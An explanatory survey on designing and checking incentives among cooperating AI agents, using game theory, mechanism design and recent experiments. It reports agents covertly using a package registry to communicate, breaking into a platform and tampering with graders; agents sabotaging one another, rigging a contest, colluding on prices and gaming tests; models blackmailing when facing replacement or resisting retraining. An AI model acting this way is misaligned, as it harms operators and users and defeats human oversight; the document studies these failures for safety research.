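# Designing and Checking Incentives in Systems of Cooperating AI Agents

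## What an incentive is for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to carry out a task. Most agents now in use run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text, with ordinary software around it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, the software carries it out by calling an outside tool, and the result goes back to the model for use in the next step. The operator, whom economists call the "principal", is the person or firm that deploys the agents and whose aims they should serve.

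Operators often run several agents together, as in these examples from *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026). MetaGPT splits a software project among agents in roles such as project manager, architect and developer. Chain-of-Agents divides a long document into segments, gives them to a sequence of "worker" agents, and has a "manager" agent produce the answer. Such a team serves its operator only if each agent does its share of the work and honestly passes on what it knows. Whether an agent does so depends on the rewards, rules and information it gets.

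### Four agents and a shared program

Suppose four agents maintain a shared program, and each can check one part of it for faults. A check takes 2 points from the checker and adds 6 points to team value, the worth of the joint outcome to the operator. Four checks add 24 points and take 8, for a net gain of 16. Each check yields the same net gain regardless of how many others are made, so the operator does best if all four agents check. But the checker loses 2 points for a gain that goes to the team, so whether it will check depends on how much of the 6 points it receives in return, which the example has not yet specified.

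Most people dislike work, but a designer could in principle write an AI agent's reward so that it has no temptation to shirk, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents*. A check still takes time that the agent could spend on its own task. It also takes tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens as a factor of production, much as an economist treats labor. Wherever time or tokens count in an agent's payoff, the agent can face moral hazard, the temptation to save them by withholding effort that others cannot see. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies language agents in this position, where the agent makes the effort and a teammate gets most of the benefit.

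### The basic terms

A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes for one agent. An incentive is the difference in that agent's payoff between one action and another, given what the others do. If checking adds $b$ points to the checker's own payoff and subtracts 2, its incentive to check is $b - 2$. The checker therefore gains 3 points by checking when $b = 5$ and loses 1 when $b = 1$. The operator's 6 points don't affect this incentive unless a rule includes them in the checker's payoff.

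A game consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. Hao and colleagues add a further element, information, meaning what each player knows when it chooses. With two choices apiece, check or skip, the four agents have $2^4 = 16$ combinations, so a full description of their game takes 64 payoffs. An equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, unless another kind is named) is a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own:

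$$U_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \sigma_i.$$

Here $\sigma_i^*$ is agent $i$'s strategy, $\sigma_{-i}^*$ is the other agents' strategies, and $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff. Hao and colleagues also define an agent's deviation gain as the most it could add to its payoff by changing only its own strategy. In equilibrium every agent's deviation gain is zero. An equilibrium may still be poor for the operator, and a game may have several equilibria, some much worse than others.

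A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports and actions into outcomes and rewards. It is incentive compatible if no single agent gains by misreporting or disobeying. The strict version requires honesty to be an agent's best choice whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. A weaker version requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest too.

Sensible-looking rules often fail even the weaker condition. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who may want to buy it. Neither knows what it is worth to the other. They name prices simultaneously, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would happen, meaning every sale where Peter values the piano more than Erika does. But Erika does better by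 asking slightly more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have gained her very little and gets a higher price in the rest. Peter likewise does better by bidding slightly less than it is worth to him. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each price is a linear function of the trader's value, then in the best equilibrium a sale happens only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by more than 1/4, and 7 out of every 16 worthwhile sales are lost.

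### Where an agent's payoff comes from

Economists usually take a person's preferences as given, but an AI agent's payoff can be traced to four possible sources: the reward used in training, the objective in its instructions, the payments or resources it gets at deployment, and the selection of which agents stay in use.

Training comes first in time. Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring rule assigns the answer a number, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) writes the usual objective as

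$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)],$$

the expected reward $R$, between 0 and 1, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. The score may come from software tests or from a prediction of how human raters would judge the answer. Either way it covers only what somebody thought to score. Hadfield and Koh compare it to an employment contract, which can never provide for every contingency, and conclude that although AI agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing."

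A model receives instructions later, mostly in a system prompt, which is text that the operator supplies and the model reads along with the user's request. These instructions can include explicit payoffs. In the game in *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each chooses between two actions. In one condition, every agent sees its own payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions, and in one variant the prompt also tells all four to make their own payoff their primary objective. The role and the payoffs are both part of the instructions, but they may favor different actions. Experiments are needed to show whether models act on payoffs stated in a prompt.

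Deployment adds money and computing resources. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency that agents would use among themselves, describes an agent's funds by

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + R_t - K_t,$$

where $T_t$ is the balance in period $t$, $R_t$ the revenue (no longer the training reward) and $K_t$ the running cost. An agent that cannot pay for its tokens cannot act at all. Even so, a balance is not quite a wage. Money moves a person because of what it buys. It moves a program only if training or an instruction has tied the program's choices to the balance, or if agents that run out of funds drop out and leave the thrifty ones behind.

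That last possibility is selection, which doesn't require the agent to see a score. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Alignment by Socialization* that selection is already common. A training loop keeps the instances that earned reward and drops the rest; a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one; a platform cuts off an instance that breaks a rule. In their example, many copies of one agent face the same choice between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 percent, and within a generation the rewarded action is the same for every copy. Copies that chose the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear.

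A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. If every copy does so, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Let a share $f$ of the copies choose the task, and let each successful copy leave $m$ successors. The line's long-run growth rate is then

$$\log m + 0.8 \log f + 0.2 \log (1 - f),$$

which is largest at $f = 0.8$. A copy that follows this mixture succeeds only $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ percent of the time, yet the mixture is what spreads. The result depends on the shared draw. If each copy faced its own independent draw, always choosing the task would be best for the line as well.

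People can select among agents without meaning to. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users of AI assistants. The less successful users copy the AI model and general attitude that more successful users chose. Some combinations of model and attitude come to dominate the population of agents, though no one decides what it should look like.

### Why the sources disagree

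Different people set these four things at different times, with different information. For example, one of the four checkers is prompted to check its part of the program, but its training may have rewarded finished tasks and penalized long outputs, each check uses up some of its token budget, and its operator may renew whichever agents close the most requests in a week. Only the prompt favors checking, so an analyst who takes the payoffs from the prompt alone will model the wrong game.

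Training can strengthen behavior the developer did not intend. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what reinforcement learning favors, considers a coding agent whose reward counts the tests its code passes. If some of the tests contain mistakes, an agent that satisfies the mistaken tests too will outscore one that only writes correct code, and training will reinforce what it did. The essay also distinguishes reward from selection, since a behavior can earn high reward and still be trained away. Suppose developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful act to see which agents take it. An agent that pursues reward accepts, even though the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an agent that pursues its own continued influence declines to avoid being detected. These two agents may be hard to tell apart in ordinary training.

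In a large case from the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The only measure of success was capturing a "flag" from a target program. Brennan and colleagues report that the agents found a package registry they could all reach and used it as a message board, and that about 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. They also recorded refusals and cases where agents helped others without gaining anything themselves. Brennan and colleagues note that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behavior.

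Developers have a remedy that employers lack, which is further training. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that most economic models hold an agent's preferences fixed, whereas training can change an AI's payoff in response to what it did before. It also notes that an AI aware of being in training may act to avoid the change.

### From Hurwicz to algorithms

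The theory behind these terms began when Leonid Hurwicz asked which rules would produce a desired outcome. Economists had long done the opposite, taking institutions as given and working out what they would produce. In *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (1977), Arrow and Hurwicz wrote that the structure of the economic system "is to be regarded as an unknown." The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) dates the start of the theory to 1960, when Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every set of messages. In 1972 he introduced incentive compatibility and proved that, in a standard exchange economy where nobody may end up worse off for taking part, no mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy can produce fully efficient outcomes.

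A parallel school developed around V. N. Burkov in the Soviet Union from 1969. Novikov (2026) reports in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that the two traditions did not cite each other at first. Burkov studied organizations whose governing body plans and rewards its subordinates' work. An operator with a team of agents is closer to such an organization than to a market.

Critics had faulted game theory for treating people as tireless calculators, and Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, suggested that this description might fit software better. It fits language models less well than earlier programs, since they learn from human writing and, as Hadfield and Koh note, may pick up human biases. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, then built a formal model for machines on the internet, which have different owners and cannot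 be assumed to follow a protocol. Their mechanism combines an algorithm that picks the outcome with payments that make honest participation worthwhile. They also asked whether a computer can work out both in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

That requirement matters because the best-known honest mechanisms must find the exact optimum, which takes far too long for many problems. Replacing it with a fast approximation usually destroys the incentive to be honest. Nisan and Ronen's main example was scheduling. Each machine privately knows how long it needs for each job, and the designer wants the last job done as early as possible. One rule that gives the machines a reason to report truthfully assigns each job to the machine that reports the shortest time and pays it an amount equal to the second-shortest reported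 time. Suppose there are four jobs and four machines, one needing 59 minutes per job and the others 60. The first machine gets all four jobs and finishes after 236 minutes. Giving each machine one job would take only 60 minutes.

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic honest mechanism can guarantee better than $n$ times the optimal finishing time with $n$ machines. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) still listed this among the most important open problems of the field. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) proved it, even for mechanisms with unlimited computing time. With four machines, then, a deterministic honest mechanism can produce a schedule that takes four times as long as the optimal one in the worst case.

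### What a computational account must answer

A computational account of agent incentives would use a description of a system of agents to determine which rules to set and what the agents will do under them. The first question is whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. If tests on single agents cannot answer it, someone has to specify the players in the game, what each can do and know, and where each player's payoff comes from. AISI adds that this is difficult because capable agents may have actions no designer listed.

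Given the game, an account of incentives must cover how the operator should divide the reward for joint work so that, for instance, the four checks take place. It must also cover whether agents built on language models respond to the division at all, and how an operator can get truthful reports from agents that know more than the operator does. Agents that learn will change their strategies, so the account must also predict which strategies they will settle on. That prediction requires an equilibrium concept, and AISI lists the choice of one for AI agents as an open problem.

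Incentive compatibility constrains only individual agents. Agents that set prices or check each other's work may still be able to gain by colluding against the operator or the public. To judge whether incentives are sound in methods where agents reward or influence one another, the Cooperative AI Foundation looks for good collective outcomes and an equilibrium when everyone adopts the method, and for robustness when some do not. How many of these properties has anyone shown for real agents?

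## Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Developers still test their models mostly one at a time. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found almost no tests of interacting agents in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. The exceptions were some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a simulated business competition. But an agent's incentives depend on what other agents do, so testing it alone measures its incentives in only one situation.

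Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show how much this can matter for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let a human stop or correct it. Each agent in their model can act at once, wait for human approval, or switch itself off. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose agents detect the same cyber threat. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's:

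| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

A test of the first agent alone covers only the right-hand column, where waiting gives it 5 and acting gives it 4, so it waits and passes. It also waits if it expects the second agent to wait. But if it expects the second agent to act, waiting gives it 2 and acting gives it 3, so it acts. The game therefore has two equilibria. Either both agents wait and get 6 each, or both act without asking anyone and get 3 each. The same agents can reach either one, depending on what they expect each other to do.

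More testing can solve this problem only for small teams. In a team of 80 agents with two choices each, every agent faces $2^{79}$ combinations of choices by the others, or about $6 \times 10^{23}$, which is too many to test. A designer who knows the payoffs can instead use a theory of incentives to work out which combinations are stable.

### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

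Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

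In a conflict, the agents' goals partly differ, and they end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. An assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later serves that user very well, but if every assistant does this, nobody can get a table.

Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group don't want. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes, for example, a pricing game in which competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

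The incentives differ in each case. Agents that miscoordinate would all switch to a better outcome if they could find it together. In a conflict, an agent may gain from an act that harms the group. Colluding agents gain together at someone else's expense. A remedy for one failure can therefore contribute to another. A private channel would have helped the drivers, but it helped the sellers fix prices. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but warn that more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse.

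### What Anthropic's agents did together

In one of the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026 on groups of its Claude models, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job. A single agent that asks this often does little harm, but when many do, the congestion affects everyone. Each agent still seems to improve its own chances by asking more often. This is a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, although Anthropic did not measure what an agent would have lost by asking less.

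Copies of one model can also conflict with each other because they make similar choices. When 30 agents began building a computer game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch (a separate line of work on the code). The name is harmless when only one agent picks it, so testing a single agent would not have revealed the problem.

In the main version of that experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They shared a forum and a code repository, and submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only when someone merges them into the shared code. The share of pull requests that got merged fell as teams grew, and it fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and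 the agents then abandoned them.

Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while also doing real work on common files. Measuring only the share of changes merged would have hidden this difference. Assigning roles, or naming one agent chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad.

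A third experiment gave three copies of the same model incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. An agent working alone could have carried out any of these ordinary instructions. But when all three were at work, agents of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own.

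Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled. In other episodes, all agents but one gave up. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Some Mythos agents made peace only after locking the others out, so a truce was not always a sign of restraint. Truces also did not always give users what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents devised a small mechanism of their own, a performance contest between the languages, and the losers dropped their own instructions. One agent tried to rig the contest by looking for measures that would seem neutral but favor its language.

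### Does a shared goal remove the problem?

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, notes that most multi-agent systems today are each run by a single actor. That actor can give every agent the same goal. The agents would then seem to have no reason to shirk, lie or fight, and a theory of incentives would seem unnecessary.

This objection is partly right. If every agent's payoff equals team value, and all the agents judge that value alike, the best joint plan is an equilibrium. No agent can gain by abandoning it, because that would require raising team value above its maximum. When one agent announces what it will do, the others can also believe it and adapt, because it would gain nothing by lying.

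Agents with the same aim still have to find the plan. The two driving models shared an aim, and so did the teams building a game. Another of Anthropic's experiments compares groups with single agents. Four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all had favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Anthropic mentions no reward for withholding facts. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, and groups of other models in 17 to 36 percent.

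Safety can be lost in the same way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on ten consulting assignments and two software projects where business aims conflicted with ethical ones. With Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics. Their consulting proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points lower excluding refusals to do the work. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who raised them. The gap depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly closed on the consulting tasks and one software project but not on the other. The OpenAI models tested showed no general gap.

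In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. A project manager and eight coders, all the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and cost an average of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The program could not meet both targets, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice.

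Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. The share of cases caught was lower for teams than for single agents by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator could not have predicted either Mythos Preview result from how the model behaved as a single agent.

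In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice harm, or try to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though they explained less in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The most reliable remedy was to give everyone a written safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. Neither group chat nor peer review reliably helped. In peer review, agents may approve work they have not checked.

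The remedy kept the shared goal and changed who was responsible for it, which suggests that the original problem was coordination. But the designated coder also got a new instruction, and instructions partly determine an agent's payoff. If training has rewarded coders for staying within their assignments, each may get a higher payoff by leaving a fault in a neighbor's code alone. The experiment did not measure individual payoffs, so it cannot rule out an incentive problem.

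A single operator can easily create conflicting incentives by giving each agent its own jobs to run through a shared queue, or by issuing contradictory instructions. Anthropic based its experiment with three programming languages on behavior it had seen in real use. Training can also create conflicting incentives. Anderson points out that if developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a joint task, agents gain by claiming undue credit or by hiding their work so that others cannot take credit for it.

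Agents may also share a goal that differs from the operator's. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Better coordination among these agents would have made the problem worse.

Having several users adds a further difficulty. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated everyday tasks in which people share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The comparison changes both the number of agents and whose wishes each one serves, so it does not isolate incentives. The remedies suggest that both matter. A leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents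 that shared a budget, while food orders went better when agents had to read their messages before ordering.

Even a truly common payoff is not enough if agents disagree about what will produce it. Agrawal and colleagues show this with a firm whose two agents each control one advertising campaign. Both agents care only about the firm's profit, and one marketing manager oversees them. The manager knows the true profit $u$ of each campaign but sometimes errs, approving a single campaign with probability $e^{u/\beta}/(e^{u/\beta}+1)$, where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. An agent whose estimate of $u$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ will wait for approval, when it is alone, exactly if

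$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma = \beta = 1$ the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48, which is below the limit, and the other's to lose 0.48, so each would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. If the second agent waits, the first expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, because waiting lets the manager run only the second agent's campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent therefore launches. The second then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. By their own estimates, the first agent gets −0.10 and the second gets 0.10. If both had waited, they would have expected 0.39 and 0.40, so the incentives fail even though the agents share one overseer and one goal.

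The margins in the example are small. The agents in the model also decide at the same time and cannot talk to each other, though talking might have resolved their disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure under many other rules for combining the two results, but they did not test this on language models.

They also prove that the problem disappears if the worth of both actions together is $u_1 + u_2$. Whatever the second agent does then adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it doesn't affect the first agent's choice. Agents that wait when alone therefore also wait together, however many there are. Even a small departure from this sum can bring the problem back. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits when alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. But if acting together brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, the agent expects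 0.55 once it expects the other to act, and it stops waiting.

On some real tasks, a group of agents gets done close to the sum of what its members would get done alone. When Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, one agent missing a flaw did not spoil what another found. The team found about as many flaws per token as agents working separately, in the parts of the code that both covered. For tasks like this, results from single agents are a fair guide to how much a group will get done.

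## Writing down the game the agents are in

In most teams, the agents affect each other's results, though agents that search separate projects for security flaws barely do. When agents affect each other, predicting what the team will do requires writing down its game: who the players are, what each can do and observe, what each gets from every outcome, and who sets the rules.

### What to list

Suppose the operator of the four agents that maintain a shared program gives an agent 5 points for each check it reports. The check still takes 2 points from the agent. Each agent can check and report, which earns 3 points, skip the check, which earns nothing, or report a check it never made, which earns the full 5 points if the operator cannot tell. If the operator cannot tell, a false report is every agent's best choice, and the operator gives out 20 points for no checks. If we left false reports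 out of the description of the game, we would wrongly conclude that all four agents should check.

The operator might respond by assigning each part to two agents and paying only when their reports agree. If the agents cannot talk, reading the code may be the best way for each to predict what the other will report. If they can talk, they can agree to report "no faults" and skip the work. The scheme therefore depends on the agents having no channel between them, and designers don't always know which channels exist. OpenAI's agents, for example, turned a package registry into a message board. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) suggests that very similar agents may find it easy to set up such a channel because each can guess where the others will look.

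What each player observes is easy to get wrong, even in a small game. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) had language models turn written descriptions into game trees, in which each branch is a move and each endpoint lists the payoffs. The models had particular trouble with information sets, the groups of points in the tree that a player cannot tell apart. They did much better when they worked out the information sets before building the tree and received error messages to help them correct mistakes. The best model then got all 18 test games right. The models, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are now old, but a human modeler can also work out the information sets before building the tree.

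It may also be unclear who counts as a player. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world differently. A script that awards 5 points for every report doesn't adapt, so it is part of the game's rules. A language model that judges the reports might adapt, for example by approving more of them after learning that the operator keeps whichever judge approves most. In that case, it is a fifth player with its own payoff.

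Copying agents makes it harder to count the players in the game. Perrault and Wilder point out that developers can copy, branch and retrain an agent, so four copies of one model might pursue four interests or one. An agent might help its copies because it values their success in itself, or only because they share its goals. These two motives produce the same behavior until the copies' rewards conflict with the agent's own, when only the first would lead it to keep helping.

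Experimenters also cannot simply pay models as they pay human subjects, because no one knows quite what models' preferences are. Perrault and Wilder suggest having models play a role with invented rewards, or training them to value an invented currency. They consider it an open question which approach better predicts behavior outside the experiment.

The last item is who sets the rules. It may be the human who builds the system or, as Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a supervising agent that decides how to split the work and combine the answers. An analyst who studies only the human's rules will miss any that the supervisor makes up during the task.

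### One operator, many agents

Rauba and colleagues propose using the principal-agent model, a standard model in economics, for teams with a supervisor. In this model, one party delegates a task to others who know things it doesn't and whose goals may differ from its own. This can lead to moral hazard and to adverse selection, where an agent hides its traits, such as how able it is.

There is a strong case that supervisors lack information. Each sub-agent has its own prompt, tools and intermediate results, and usually passes on only its output. A supervising model could ask for everything, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long texts. A human supervisor would soon spend more time reading than the task would have taken. Even a full transcript may not help, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached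 its answer.

The evidence for conflicting goals is less direct. Rauba and colleagues rely largely on simulations in which models deceived or blackmailed people after learning that they faced replacement, or when their goals clashed with their employer's. These results show that serious conflicts can occur, but not how often they occur when one agent asks another to check some code. Ordinary conflicts may matter more, such as when checking would use up much of an agent's token budget. The model is also of little use to a team whose agents share a goal but fail to coordinate.

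One objection is that language models may not be rational. Rauba and colleagues reply that rationality is a useful simplification even for people, and that it fits agents trained to optimize an objective better than it fits people. This is plausible for the training objective, but the payoff an analyst writes down may differ from it. Another objection is that better technology will let supervisors see everything. Rauba and colleagues answer that without monitoring costs there would be little reason to delegate. But an operator may still delegate to get work done in parallel, so the gap between what supervisors and agents know could shrink without delegation disappearing.

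The model is attractive mainly because its remedies already exist. A designer can restrict which outcomes are possible or change the payoff of each outcome. In a gold mine example, an employer who cannot see a worker's effort expects 1,000 under a flat wage and about 1,433 with a bonus for finding gold.

Some AI risks also have familiar names in this model. An agent that secretly works against its principal now is a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well to win trust it will abuse later is a case of adverse selection. The distinction depends on when the two parties make their contract. AI systems don't sign contracts, so Rauba and colleagues suggest treating public release as that moment. The supervisor is often a language model too, so the operator has the same problem with the supervisor that the supervisor has with the sub-agents.

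### Several operators, one agent each

When agents work for different people, one principal is not enough. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model the agents' game and their principals' game side by side, with the same actions but possibly different payoffs. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road:

| | Second takes motorway | Second takes beach road |
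|---|---|---|
| **First takes motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First takes beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If one had taken the beach road, the average payoff would have been 4. Each car serves its own passenger perfectly, but the passengers still do worse on average than they could.

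Sourbut and colleagues use four separate measures. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, and individual capability is how much of its achievable payoff the agent obtains. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. Collective capability is how much better the agents do together than in their worst equilibrium.

These measures put a limit on what the principals can lose. In the simplest case, where each agent's payoffs are on the same scale as its principal's and the scale is the same for all, the limit is

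$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1 - \mathit{IA}_i) \;+\; (w_0 - w_\epsilon) \;+\; (1 - \mathit{CC})(w_\star - w_0).$$

The left side is the principals' average loss compared with their best joint outcome. On the right, $\mathit{IA}_i$ is the alignment of agent $i$ with its principal, $\hat m_i$ is the strength of that principal's preferences, $n$ is the number of agents, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the measure of distance between preferences. The agents average $w_\star$ at best and $w_0$ in their worst equilibrium, and mistakes can lower that worst average to $w_\epsilon$. $\mathit{CC}$ is collective capability. For the cars, alignment is perfect, neither makes a mistake, and collective capability is zero, so the limit is $0 + 0 + (4 - 3) = 1$, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

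Collective alignment affects a different gap, between the 6 each passenger would like and the average of 4 that even perfect cooperation yields. This gap exists because no pair of routes gives both passengers 6.

In random games with about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed play, because estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, and an observer may never see that.

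The separation helps an operator decide what to fix, since retraining a misaligned car won't end congestion. But in the model, each principal has one agent and only the agents act, so it suits personal assistants that book tables for different users better than it suits a firm with 80 coding agents.

### Choosing which agents to deploy

Before any agents meet, somebody has chosen them. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game of its own, in which operators pick models, prompts and tools, and each operator's payoff depends on what the others pick. In their invented example, two firms send agents to bargain over a contract. Both choose between a strong model and a cheap one, and the second firm can add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Each cell gives the first firm's payoff, then the second's:

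| | First picks strong | First picks cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Second picks strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Second picks cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Second picks strong, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Second picks cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first firm always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool. Each ends up with a payoff of 3.90, although strong models and no tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second firm's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would have reason to oppose the ban.

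A platform can sometimes steer this choice for free. In another example, two firms choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, the first firm gets 5 points and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, those payoffs are reversed. If their choices differ, each loses 2 points. The platform promises 8 extra points to any firm that chooses language when the other doesn't. Language is then each firm's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform never pays. The promise works only if the firms believe it, and a decentralized system may have nobody who can make it.

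Operators also choose what to tell their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who enter private information into learning agents that play repeatedly for them. Two firms sell the same good at a price of $1 - q_1 - q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the amounts they produce, and each unit costs either firm 1/2. If both give their agents the true cost, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm enters 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm earns 1/32. If both firms understate their costs, they settle on a stated cost of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each. An analyst who took the agents' inputs as true would predict the wrong outcome, even with a perfect model of the agents.

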